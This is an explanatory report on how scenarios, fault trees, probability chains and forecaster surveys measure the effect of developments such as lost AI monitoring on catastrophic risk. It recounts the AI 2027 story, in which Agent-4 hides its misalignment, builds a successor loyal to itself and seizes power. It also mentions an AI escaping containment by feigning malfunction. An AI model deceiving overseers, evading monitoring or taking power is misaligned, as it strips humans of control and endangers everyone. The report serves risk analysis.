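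OpenBrain's staff disagree about what the two anomalies mean, and one reason may be that they differ on whether the anomalies are independent. A researcher might start by giving misalignment a 20% chance and judge each anomaly three times as likely if Agent-4 is misaligned as if it isn't. Either anomaly alone would raise her estimate to 43%, and both together would raise it to 69% if they are independent. A colleague who thought some quirk of Agent-4's design could explain both would stay close to 43% even after seeing the second.

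The story's main choice comes in October, after a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Some researchers want to stop, while others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. In AI Futures Project's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and changes its written rules, which makes the warning signs go away without fixing the problem. Agent-4 then designs a successor loyal to itself. By 2030 the AI systems control everything that matters, and they kill almost all humans with a biological weapon.

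### How much weight the fork gives the vote

The group was less sure that a vote to slow down would be enough than the two endings suggest when taken literally. Lifland told AXRP that even in the good ending, the people in charge had too little time to be very confident that things would go well. In a hypothetical example, if the probability of catastrophe were 90% after a vote to continue and 60% after a vote to slow down, slowing down would lower it by 30 percentage points. That is a large reduction, but far less than the 100 points it would be if the vote decided everything.

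The fork also doesn't show how much any earlier development matters, because both endings share the same story up to the vote. The theft and the unreadable reasoning might each matter more than the committee's decision. To find out, the group would need another branch in which China fails to steal Agent-2, or one in which Agent-4 still reasons in English.

The slowdown ending comes closest to testing the second of these. OpenBrain moves to a safer approach to building AI, which TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) describes as a return to designs that preserve the chain of thought, letting people catch misalignment as it emerges. But outside researchers also join the safety work and OpenBrain comes under external oversight, so a reader can't tell how much of the better outcome is due to readable reasoning.

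The group recommends neither ending. In July 2026 it published a follow-up, *AI 2040*, with a plan it does support. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies would disclose everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their work. The plan would intervene in the race well before any committee had to vote.

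### How the scenario has held up

Because the scenario includes dates and numbers, its authors could compare it with events. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, they concluded that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The results varied a lot:

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
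| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure comes from grouping related predictions before averaging. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result.

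The group converts a pace into a date by stretching the timeline for the rest of the scenario. In the original scenario, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence takes place during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take place between months 32 and 51, from late 2027 to mid-2029. When the group also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the period moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

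In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of progress to between 70% and 90%. It had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 coding scores, and changed how it measured AI's contribution to research, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. AI that a leading company would prefer to its human programmers would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%, or in early 2028 at 60%. The group also said that its forecasts now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments slowed AI down, the dates could pass without proving the forecasts wrong.

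The largest miss among the scenario's mid-2026 events was the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and concentrating their computing power. The group saw no sign of this. It also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the level of security that OpenBrain has by then. But the estimate that China's best models would be about six months behind was close to the actual figure of about seven.

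These grades mostly measure the pace of AI progress and provide little evidence about the steps that lead to catastrophe. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned the way they can grade a benchmark score. If AI reached every capability milestone on time but turned out to be trustworthy, the scenario would get full marks for pace even though its race ending was wrong. The scenario sets the theft, neuralese and the vote in 2027. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, which is a change in the direction the scenario predicts, but Astra still writes readable reasoning on many difficult tasks.

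The size of OpenBrain's lead over other American companies may matter more to the ending than the overall pace. In the story, the committee can slow American AI by slowing OpenBrain, and it worries mainly about DeepCent. If several American companies were within two months of one another, a committee that controlled only one of them would have much less power to slow the race.

### Official scenarios that make no forecast

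Governments often use scenarios to prepare for several futures at once. *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), published by the UK Government Office for Science, describes five scenarios for 2030. They are built around five critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both important and hard to predict: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries relate to one another. An important factor that is almost certain belongs in every scenario, so it can't distinguish between them, much as a development that everyone expects can't have a large relative risk.

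Both running examples appear in the British set of scenarios. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", developers release very capable but unpredictable open-source models in the late 2020s, and misuse and accidents cause serious harm. This resembles the cheap capability gain that *AI 2027* leaves out. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", one system may have become so general that nobody can evaluate it across all its uses. METR's trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol was an early, milder version. The other scenarios concern lost jobs, a "Wild West" of many moderately capable systems, and AI that disappoints its investors.

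The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a simpler division in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), with four scenarios in which progress in AI capabilities stalls, slows down, continues or accelerates. It regards all four as plausible. A sudden capability gain would be evidence of acceleration. A loss of monitoring would be harder to match to a scenario, because a company could adopt an unreadable design whether progress was fast or slow.

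Neither set of scenarios has a single event that decides the outcome. The British scenarios give weight to broad factors such as safety, but several factors change from one scenario to the next, so the difference in harm can't be attributed to any one of them. Having five British scenarios also doesn't mean that each has a 20% chance, and the real future may combine parts of several or resemble none.

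### Exploring a path because it is plausible

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, defends studying a path to catastrophe that may not be the most likely one. He compares this to planning a space mission at NASA, where engineers examine a failure if it is plausible enough to deserve attention, without having to show that it will happen.

Bales' path depends on three claims. The first is that AI causes several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. The second is that these harms interact and together do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The third is that the combined damage causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe. Bales' account is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but explains in more detail how one harm makes another worse.

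The main mechanism is a decline in society's ability to respond to problems, which is a risk factor in Ord's sense. Inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms, so they have less reason to use their influence to stop them. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

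Bales sees three ways this could end in catastrophe. A small group could gain lasting and extreme power, people could gradually hand control of society to competing AI systems, or AI could seize power. He thinks a takeover is more plausible in a society already weakened by the other harms, because AI systems would need less ability to succeed and people would be worse at stopping them. This makes the polycrisis an intermediate development on the way to a takeover, as well as a possible catastrophe itself.

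The running examples fit into Bales's account at different points. Cheap AI could let more groups carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and responding to these threats would exhaust governments. A loss of monitoring would matter most during the gradual handover, when people might no longer be able to work out which systems were causing a problem. Bales assumes that change stays slow enough for humans to keep up, at least with the help of AI, so his account does not cover the explosive progress in *AI 2027*.

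Bales also focuses on what could go wrong, and mostly sets aside ways AI might improve cyber defence or help governments work better. This is reasonable in a search for dangers, but it means the paper can't show how likely they are. A conclusion that depends on three plausible claims can still be unlikely. If the harms had a 70% chance of occurring, a 50% chance of then interacting badly, and a 5% chance of then causing an existential catastrophe, the whole path would have a probability of 1.75%. Bales could accept that figure, since a 1.75% risk to humanity's entire future would clearly deserve study.

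### Why detail can mislead

Adding a detail to a story can make it more convincing, but can't make it more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) with 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a 1982 forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the next year, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would be suspended, and gave an average of 0.47%. The second scenario can't be more probable because it includes the first, but the invasion gave people a reason to imagine the suspension.

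*AI 2027* could affect its readers in the same way. Suppose a reader gives each of five steps a 70% chance if the previous ones have happened: automated research, unreadable reasoning, misalignment, a decision to continue, and a successful takeover. Each step seems likely, but the probability of all five is only 17%. Adding the 6–4 vote, the month and the biological weapon would lower that probability much further.

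A detailed story can still give a reader a good reason to become more worried. If she had thought a takeover nearly impossible because she couldn't see how it would begin, learning of a believable route should raise her estimate of the probability of a takeover by any route, including those nobody has written down. That estimate must always be at least as high as her estimate for the story itself, and she would be mistaken to treat the story's particular route as the forecast.

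The AI Futures Project was aware of part of this problem. Lifland says the group wrote two endings partly because it worried that a single one would make it look more confident than it was. Its other defence of detail is that concrete stories reveal connections and gaps that vague ones hide. For example, the group tried for some time to write a slowdown ending in which solving alignment took longer than a few months, but it couldn't find a believable way for the major powers to allow that much delay. The difficulty exposed a weakness in any plan that relies on a long pause, although writers with different views of international politics might have found a way.

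Scenarios can test plans in the same way. A developer that relies on reading its models' reasoning can ask what it would do if OpenBrain's breakthrough happened in its own laboratory. If it would have no other way to detect sabotage, it has found a weakness in its plan, whether the scenario's probability is 30% or 3%. It needs that probability only to decide how much to spend on fixing the weakness.

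## How do causal models put a number on an intermediate development?

A causal model sets out how events could combine to produce a catastrophe and how probable each event is. It therefore covers many sequences of events, whereas a narrative scenario follows one, or two if its writers add a fork. To put a number on an intermediate development, such as a failure of monitoring, an analyst can suppose that it has happened, keep the rest of the model the same, and calculate how much the total risk changes.

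### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from the bad outcome, which engineers call the top event, and works down through the events that could combine to cause it. Under an AND gate, every event must happen. Under an OR gate, one is enough. For two independent events with probabilities p and q,

P(both) = p × q

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

In an invented tree for an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a country's power grid, the attack succeeds if a hostile state OR a criminal gang attempts it with a rented model, AND monitoring fails at the company that runs the model. Each group has a 10% chance of trying in a given year, and the monitoring has a 20% chance of failing. The chance of at least one attempt is 19%, so the probability of the top event, a successful attack, is 19% × 20%, or 3.8%.

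If the company loses all its monitoring, the risk rises to 19%, five times as high. If a cheap capability gain instead raises the gang's chance of trying to 50%, the chance of at least one attempt rises to 55% and the risk to 11%, about three times as high. If both happen, the risk rises to 55%, more than fourteen times the original, because effects on opposite sides of an AND gate multiply.

All of this assumes that the events are independent, meaning that knowing whether one has happened gives no information about the others. That is doubtful here, because a gang that can cheaply train its own model doesn't need to rent one, so the company's monitoring won't detect it. The gang then succeeds whenever it tries, and the risk is 1 − (0.5 × 0.98), or 51%, instead of 11%. An analyst who entered the cheap method only under "attackers" would miss most of its effect.

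### A tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applies the method to an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds humans in all respects. The top event is a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction, that this superintelligence causes after gaining enough of an advantage to dominate the world. Barrett and Baum don't define "major global catastrophe" further, but they don't count humanity's loss of control as a catastrophe in itself.

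Six conditions must all hold. The first three give the AI its advantage, and the other three lead it to use that advantage destructively.

| Condition | Interventions in the model |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | None |
| Someone builds a "seed" AI that can start the process | Review boards that stop or defund risky projects |
| Containment fails | Review boards, enhanced human abilities, restrictions built into the AI, other AIs that restrain it |
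| Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail | Support for safety research |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | None |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | None |

A sudden capability gain falls under the third condition as a "hard takeoff", an improvement too fast for people to intervene. It could come from faster hardware, smarter software, or a large stock of existing hardware that the AI can take over. A training method that needs less compute might contribute to the last of these by letting the same chips support far more AI. A hard takeoff would also weaken the protection under the fourth condition, because some researchers hope to train an AI towards safe goals while it is still improving, and they would have no time to do so.

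Failed monitoring has no branch of its own. It matters mainly because review boards can't stop a project they don't know about, and Barrett and Baum note that boards could overlook secret projects. It also matters if an AI escapes containment by deceiving the people in charge of it, for example by pretending to malfunction so that they temporarily switch the containment off. To weight the loss of monitoring, an analyst would have to decide how much to adjust each of several branches.

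Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because they considered many of the values too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They were also unsure of the tree's structure. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals and goals that stay stable as the AI improves, and label the gate above them "AND/OR?". If each measure has an independent 30% chance of failing, the attempt to make the goals safe fails 0.8% of the time when any one measure is enough, because all four must fail, and 76% of the time when all four are needed, because one failure is enough. Better estimates for the individual measures would do little to narrow that gap.

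### Measuring a component's importance

Once a tree has probabilities, engineers can calculate how much each component matters. The usual measures compare the total risk, P(U), with the risk if the component is certain to fail, P(U|c), or certain to work, P(U|not c).

| Measure | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Risk achievement worth | P(U\|c) / P(U) | How many times higher the risk would be if the component failed |
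| Risk reduction worth | P(U) / P(U\|not c) | How many times lower the risk would be if it always worked |
| Birnbaum importance | P(U\|c) − P(U\|not c) | The difference in risk between failure and success |
| Fussell–Vesely importance, in a common form | [P(U) − P(U\|not c)] / P(U) | The share of the risk that would disappear if it always worked |

Risk achievement worth has the same formula as relative risk, with the component's failure as the intermediate development. Ord's measure of a risk factor is the numerator of the Fussell–Vesely formula.

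The measures can rank the same two developments in opposite orders. The two invented forecasts used earlier provide an example. Both have an overall risk of 5%, with the loss of monitoring 20% likely and the cheap capability gain 80% likely.

| Measure | Loss of monitoring | Cheap capability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk achievement worth | 2 | 1.2 |
| Risk reduction worth | 1.3 | 5 |
| Birnbaum importance | 6.25 points | 5 points |
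| Fussell–Vesely importance | 25% | 80% |

Losing monitoring would be worse news, but preventing the cheap gain would reduce risk more if both are causes. An engineer would use risk achievement worth to decide which working safeguards to protect, and risk reduction worth to decide which weak points to fix. A list of "the most important developments" means little unless its author specifies which of these questions it answers.

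### Four layers of protection

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity might survive. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy humanity, either because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because people ban the research (a cultural plateau). If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable any system that would do so (oversight). Destruction requires all four layers to fail, so the four failures form an AND gate. The paper defines destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and it considers a period of a few thousand years.

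Cappelen and colleagues calculate the total risk by multiplying the chances that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. Their "moderate optimist" gives each of the four layers a 50% chance of failing, so the total risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If oversight is certain to fail, three layers remain and the risk doubles to 12.5%. If each layer has only a 20% chance of failing, the total risk is 0.16%, and the certain failure of oversight multiplies it by five, to 0.8%. The table repeats the calculation for the other characters they imagine.

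| View | Chance that oversight fails | Total risk | Risk without oversight | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 |
| Each layer fails 20% of the time | 20% | 0.16% | 0.8% | 5 |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% | 2 |
| "Alignment fan" | 60% | 21.6% | 36% | 1.7 |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 90% | 47.9% | 53.2% | 1.1 |
| Pessimist | 90% | 65.6% | 72.9% | 1.1 |

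The last column is always 1 divided by the chance that oversight fails. This is the ceiling on relative risk described earlier, and the model reaches it because no catastrophe happens while oversight works. Someone who is calm about AI because she trusts oversight must therefore treat its loss as a serious change, while a pessimist who never expected it to work can consistently treat the loss as minor. The order is different in percentage points, where the loss adds 6.25 points for the moderate optimist but only 0.64 for the person who expects each layer to fail 20% of the time, because she still has three good layers left.

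These figures are for a permanent loss. A company that can't read its newest model's reasoning this year might recover the ability next year, and other companies might never lose it. If such an episode raised the moderate optimist's estimate of the chance of an eventual oversight failure from 50% to 60%, the total would rise only to 7.5%.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight could last, because small risks accumulate. A 0.1% yearly chance of a fatal lapse becomes a 63% chance over a thousand years. They also expect developers to keep making safe systems more powerful, which would repeatedly create dangers that existing safeguards don't cover. If they are right, most people should already think oversight is likely to fail, and the relative risk from losing it is low.

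A cheap capability gain would weaken the first two layers by making a technical plateau less likely and a ban harder to enforce, since more groups could break it. If it ruled out the plateau and raised the chance that a ban fails from 50% to 80%, the moderate optimist's risk would rise from 6.25% to 20%. In this example, the gain raises the risk more than a complete loss of oversight would, although each removes only one layer outright.

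Layers can also work against each other. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city, so nobody is frightened into banning further research, and a later system that can evade the technology destroys humanity. Conversely, a lapse in oversight could lower the overall risk if it caused a limited disaster that led to a ban. If the moderate optimist thinks that losing oversight would reduce the chance that a ban fails from 50% to 30%, the risk without oversight is 7.5%, and the relative risk falls from 2 to 1.2.

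### Carlsmith's chain

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also multiplies probabilities, to estimate the risk that misaligned, power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. It lists the steps towards catastrophe rather than the protections against it, and gives each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
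|---|---|---|
| Building AI that plans, acts strategically and outperforms people at important tasks becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
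| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Neither running example is a step in this chain, so an analyst has to decide which steps each would affect. A cheap capability gain that made the first step certain would raise the total to 7.9%. Losing the ability to monitor AI would make it harder to correct systems that had begun to seek power. If that raised the probability of the fifth step from 40% to 60%, the total would be 7.7%. Both relative risks are about 1.5, but the first follows directly from Carlsmith's figures, while the second depends on a guess about how much correction relies on monitoring.

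Critics object that long chains like this one understate risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, so the product comes out too low. If six steps each deserve 90%, their combined probability is 53%, but an analyst who gives each one 70% gets 12%. People also forget to condition each step on the earlier ones. If the first four steps have already happened, something has gone badly wrong with AI development, and the fifth should look more likely than it does today.

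A single chain can also leave out other routes to the same end. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) allows for two. In its formula for human extinction or permanent disempowerment,

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄,

p₁ is the probability of transformative AI and p₂ the probability that it then takes over. Doom follows if the AI is not well aligned (p₃), or if it is well aligned but people can't correct it (p₄). With every probability at 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%. An analyst who stopped after the first would miss a third of the risk.

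A defender of the method can reply that multiplying is correct as long as the probabilities are conditional and the total is treated as covering only the route described. An analyst can test for excessive caution by merging two steps, estimating the combined step directly, and checking whether the total changes. Chains also aren't inherently biased towards low risk. A person who assigns 50% to every step out of ignorance gets a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from a chain of six steps leading to it, but a 98.4% risk from a chain of six things that must all go right for humanity to survive. So the criticism seems to be a good reason to try more than one breakdown, but a weak reason to prefer an overall guess.

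Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10%. Changing both of his 40% steps to 60% would be enough to get there, which illustrates how much the total depends on one or two disputed judgements.

### When protections share a cause

The gain from adding safety techniques depends on how often they fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail in one case in ten billion. If the techniques always fail in the same cases, all ten fail 10% of the time, and using ten is no safer than using one.

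Dung and Mai compared seven real AI alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, to see how far the techniques share weaknesses. They judged that one condition, extreme or sudden growth in capability, would be a problem for four of the techniques. Training on human feedback stops working once people can no longer tell whether an AI's answers are good. Some other methods use a current model to supervise its successor, and might fail if the successor is too much more capable. The three techniques that need the fewest extra resources to add to current training shared almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. They left out monitoring and other safeguards that work on a finished model, so they did not test whether a capability jump would defeat those too.

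A Bayesian network can represent shared causes. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a probability for every combination of its causes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI developers enter an intense race. In a race, each of the four survival layers fails 80% of the time, because companies cut safety work and governments refuse to ban anything. Without a race, each fails 20% of the time. Every layer still fails 50% of the time overall, as it does for the moderate optimist, but the probability that all four fail is

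0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ = 20.6%,

more than three times 6.25%. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the same answer, provided the analyst raises them along the way. The first layer fails with a probability of 50%, the second with 68% once the first has failed, the third with 76%, and the fourth with 79%. Anyone who keeps writing 50% makes the conditioning mistake that critics of long chains describe.

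The shared cause also separates two figures that were equal before. If a forecaster learns that oversight has failed, she becomes 80% confident that there is a race and expects the other layers to fail too. Her estimate rises to 41%, a relative risk of 2. But suppose oversight fails for an unrelated reason, such as a new model design that happens to be unreadable. The chance of a race stays at 50%, and the risk is

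0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%,

only 1.26 times the original. Engineers who set a component to "failed" and leave everything else unchanged are calculating this second number. Risk achievement worth therefore equals relative risk only when the failure is not also a sign of something else. In this network, more than two thirds of the rise from 20.6% to 41% comes from what the failure reveals about the race.

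Shared causes also affect which safeguards are worth adding. A new check that fails only 5% of the time is useless if it fails whenever all the existing checks do. One that fails 40% of the time would remove 60% of the remaining risk if its failures were independent of theirs. Dung and Mai therefore recommend prioritizing techniques with unusual weaknesses, often even over more reliable ones.

### Bayesian networks for cyberattacks

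Researchers took up the task of supplying probabilities again in 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites a study of a single area, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which models a set of attack scenarios first without AI, as a baseline, and then with it. The study connects indicators of AI ability, such as scores on the hacking benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench, to estimates of the factors that determine the harm. Human experts and language models both supply estimates. Repeated sampling from the network of factors then gives a range of results instead of a single figure.

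This approach suits a capability gain well because it converts a new benchmark score into a change in expected harm. The study also divides the increase among the risk factors, considering separately how AI affects the success of attacks, their volume and the choice of targets. Such a division needs care because the effects can multiply one another. In an invented case, AI doubles the number of attacks, makes each 1.5 times as likely to succeed, and makes each success 1.2 times as harmful. Expected harm is then 3.6 times the baseline. Cancelling the first effect alone would remove 69% of the increase, cancelling the second 46%, and cancelling the third 23%. These shares add up to 138%, so no single factor causes a fixed part of the total.

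Expected harm differs from the probability of catastrophe. A thousand moderate thefts and one attack that disables a national grid could have the same expected harm, but perhaps only the attack would count as a catastrophe. Benchmark scores measure what an AI system can do, so a company could lose its ability to monitor the system without changing any of the causal model's inputs.

### Maps of technical milestones

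When nobody can supply credible probabilities, analysts can still ask which advances would make many others possible. Cremer and Whittlestone, in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, propose a method for finding these advances, which they call canaries after the birds that warned miners of bad air. Researchers interview experts to collect milestones on the way to some transformative event. The experts then attend a workshop, where they receive brief training in causal diagrams and split into groups with mixed backgrounds. Each group draws arrows from each milestone to the others it makes more likely. The groups combine their maps, vote on points they can't settle by discussion, and identify the milestones with the most outgoing arrows.

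Cremer and Whittlestone carried out only the first stage with experts, interviewing 25 people, 14 of them from machine learning or AI-focused computer science and the rest from fields such as philosophy, psychology and neuroscience. The interviewer asked what current methods could not do, because listing the steps to human-level AI would have taken machine-learning researchers outside their expertise. Cremer and Whittlestone turned the answers into more than 30 milestones on the way to AI that matches an average adult at the thinking required for economically useful work.

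They then drew the map themselves, without a workshop, and described it as one of many possible versions. Two milestones stood out. One was the ability to form abstract, symbol-like representations, which they thought would support grammar, mathematical reasoning and memory. The other was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations, which they thought would help AI learn continuously and cope with changing data. A later version of the work, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021), added a third, the ability to reason about things that can't be observed directly, such as another person's intentions.

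The later paper also counts bottlenecks as canaries. A bottleneck may have only one outgoing arrow, but it is the only way to reach an important milestone. In a fault tree it would sit under an AND gate, and its absence could rule out what follows, as with a precursory capability. A milestone with ten outgoing arrows might matter less if each of the ten milestones it leads to could also be reached another way. The number of arrows is therefore a rough measure of importance, with the same weakness as counting links in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram. The method allows for weighted arrows, but Cremer and Whittlestone didn't assign any weights.

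Their map has not been easy to use as a warning system, because it gives little warning when researchers can't agree on whether a milestone has been reached. Language models have since become good at grammar and much better at mathematics, but researchers still disagree about whether those models have symbol-like representations of the kind the interviewees had in mind. Narrower questions might work better. In another illustration, Cremer and Whittlestone suggest asking people who run online political campaigns what limits their influence on voters. If they answered that voters stop talking once they recognise a bot, progress in conversational AI would be the development to watch.

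Such maps rank advances by how much further progress they would allow, and an analyst still has to judge whether that progress would be dangerous. A capability gain that takes few resources fits reasonably well, because efficient learning and the ability to scale up without disproportionate computing power are both milestones. The map has no milestone for losing the ability to monitor AI. The nearest is interpretability, which is included as something researchers need to build more capable systems. Cremer and Whittlestone also warn that a good map could speed up the progress it is meant to track, by showing researchers which advances would allow the most further progress.

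## How much do forecasters say each development would change the risk?

A causal model needs a probability for every branch, and Barrett and Baum thought many of the probabilities in their model were too uncertain to estimate. Forecasters can instead estimate directly how likely a catastrophe would be if a particular development happened. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more useful to decision-makers, collected such estimates in two projects on AI.

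In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the events that would most change people's minds about the risk. They define the catastrophe as human extinction caused by AI, meaning that the world's population falls below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. This definition is much narrower than most used so far, so an AI-enabled attack that killed a billion people would count only as an intermediate development.

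### Finding the questions

The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or existential risk, and three were superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions. Each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that would change the estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Most interviews moved through three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, with each event a further step towards extinction. The researchers call the resulting chain a conditional tree. They promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

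Question writers then turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 forecasting questions, with criteria meant to prevent disputes about whether an event had happened. For example, one expert had imagined AI taking away many people's control over their own lives. In the finished question, this "administrative disempowerment" happens if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do at least one of several things, such as preventing 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, freezing the assets of 1% of the population for a year, or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months.

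These criteria are easier to check than the original idea, but they omit the expert's condition that society's response would be inadequate.

Eight superforecasters screened the 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. At this stage, five people who knew the views of experts concerned about AI well stood in for those experts. The main survey used 11 of the questions and two popular ones from the forecasting website Metaculus. The same eight superforecasters answered all 13, spending around 20 minutes on each. Eleven concerned experts each answered three or six questions chosen at random, so each question received only four to six expert answers. FRI later asked the superforecasters two more of its own questions and eight more from forecasting websites.

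The interviews produced a question close to each of the running examples, but neither question was included in the main survey. One is whether the computing power needed to match the best AI of 2035 will fall by more than half every year until 2040. Most of the estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list are already faster than that, so the question is effectively whether rapid progress will continue. The other is whether, by 2050, researchers will still lack tools for understanding the parts of the best models as well as they understand those of an older, simpler type of network. That would be a failure to gain a form of monitoring, rather than the loss of one that people already rely on.

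### The value of knowing the answer

Relative risk doesn't take into account how likely an event is, or how much a forecaster would learn if it didn't happen. McCaslin and colleagues therefore rank their questions by value of information (VOI), which covers both outcomes:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + (1 − P(c)) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U)).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability estimate is from another. For a new estimate p and an old estimate q,

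KL(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The result is zero if the two estimates are equal, and it grows as they move apart. Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. KL(p, q) is then the number of points she would expect to gain by switching from q to p, if p is right. The first half of the VOI formula is her expected gain if the development happens, multiplied by the probability that it does. The second half is the same calculation for the case where it doesn't.

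Someone who is almost sure that AI won't cause extinction has little left to learn, so even her best question gets a tiny VOI. To compare people with different starting points, the researchers divide VOI by the entropy of the starting estimate:

H = −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U)).

Entropy measures her uncertainty. It equals the maximum VOI, which is the VOI of learning for certain whether the extinction would happen. A question that scores 10% of this maximum would, on average, remove a tenth of her uncertainty.

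One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of administrative disempowerment at 0.5%. If administrative disempowerment did happen, the forecaster's estimate of extinction would rise a hundredfold, to 10%. The table compares these answers with those of a hypothetical forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance and would raise her estimate of extinction only from 0.1% to 0.15% if it happened.

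| | Actual superforecaster | Invented forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| P(U) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| P(c) | 0.5% | 50% |
| P(U\|c) | 10% | 0.15% |
| P(U\|not c) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| First half of the formula (the event happens) | 0.00183 | 0.00005 |
| Second half (it doesn't happen) | 0.00015 | 0.00008 |
| VOI | 0.00198 | 0.00013 |
| Entropy, the highest possible VOI | 0.00791 | 0.00791 |
| Share of the maximum | 25% | 1.7% |

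The actual superforecaster's score is 15 times as high, even though the event has only a 1 in 200 chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, both forecasters lower their estimates to 0.05%. The superforecaster's estimate halves because a 0.5% chance of the event times a 10% chance of extinction if it happens is 0.05%, which is half of this person's total extinction risk. Over 90% of the score comes from the unlikely case in which the event happens. In the other 199 cases out of 200, the forecaster would learn only that a very small risk was even smaller.

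Value of information can also rank developments differently from relative risk. In the two invented forecasts used earlier, both with an overall risk of 5%, the relative risk was 2 for the loss of monitoring and only 1.2 for the cheap capability gain. Their values of information are nearly equal, at 2.8% and 2.9% of the maximum. Most of the value of the monitoring question comes from the case in which monitoring fails. For the capability gain, about 86% of the value comes from the unlikely case in which it doesn't happen, because the forecaster would then lower her estimate from 5% to 1%.

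Value of information is a good guide to which questions are worth asking, but not to which events are worth preventing. It counts decreases in estimated risk as well as increases. Like the probabilities used to calculate it, it also doesn't show whether an event would cause a change in risk or only be a sign of one. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask forecasters to limit themselves to causes.

### What the two groups said

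The superforecasters initially put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 16.8%. The table gives each group's average answers to six of the FRI questions, with VOI as a share of the maximum.

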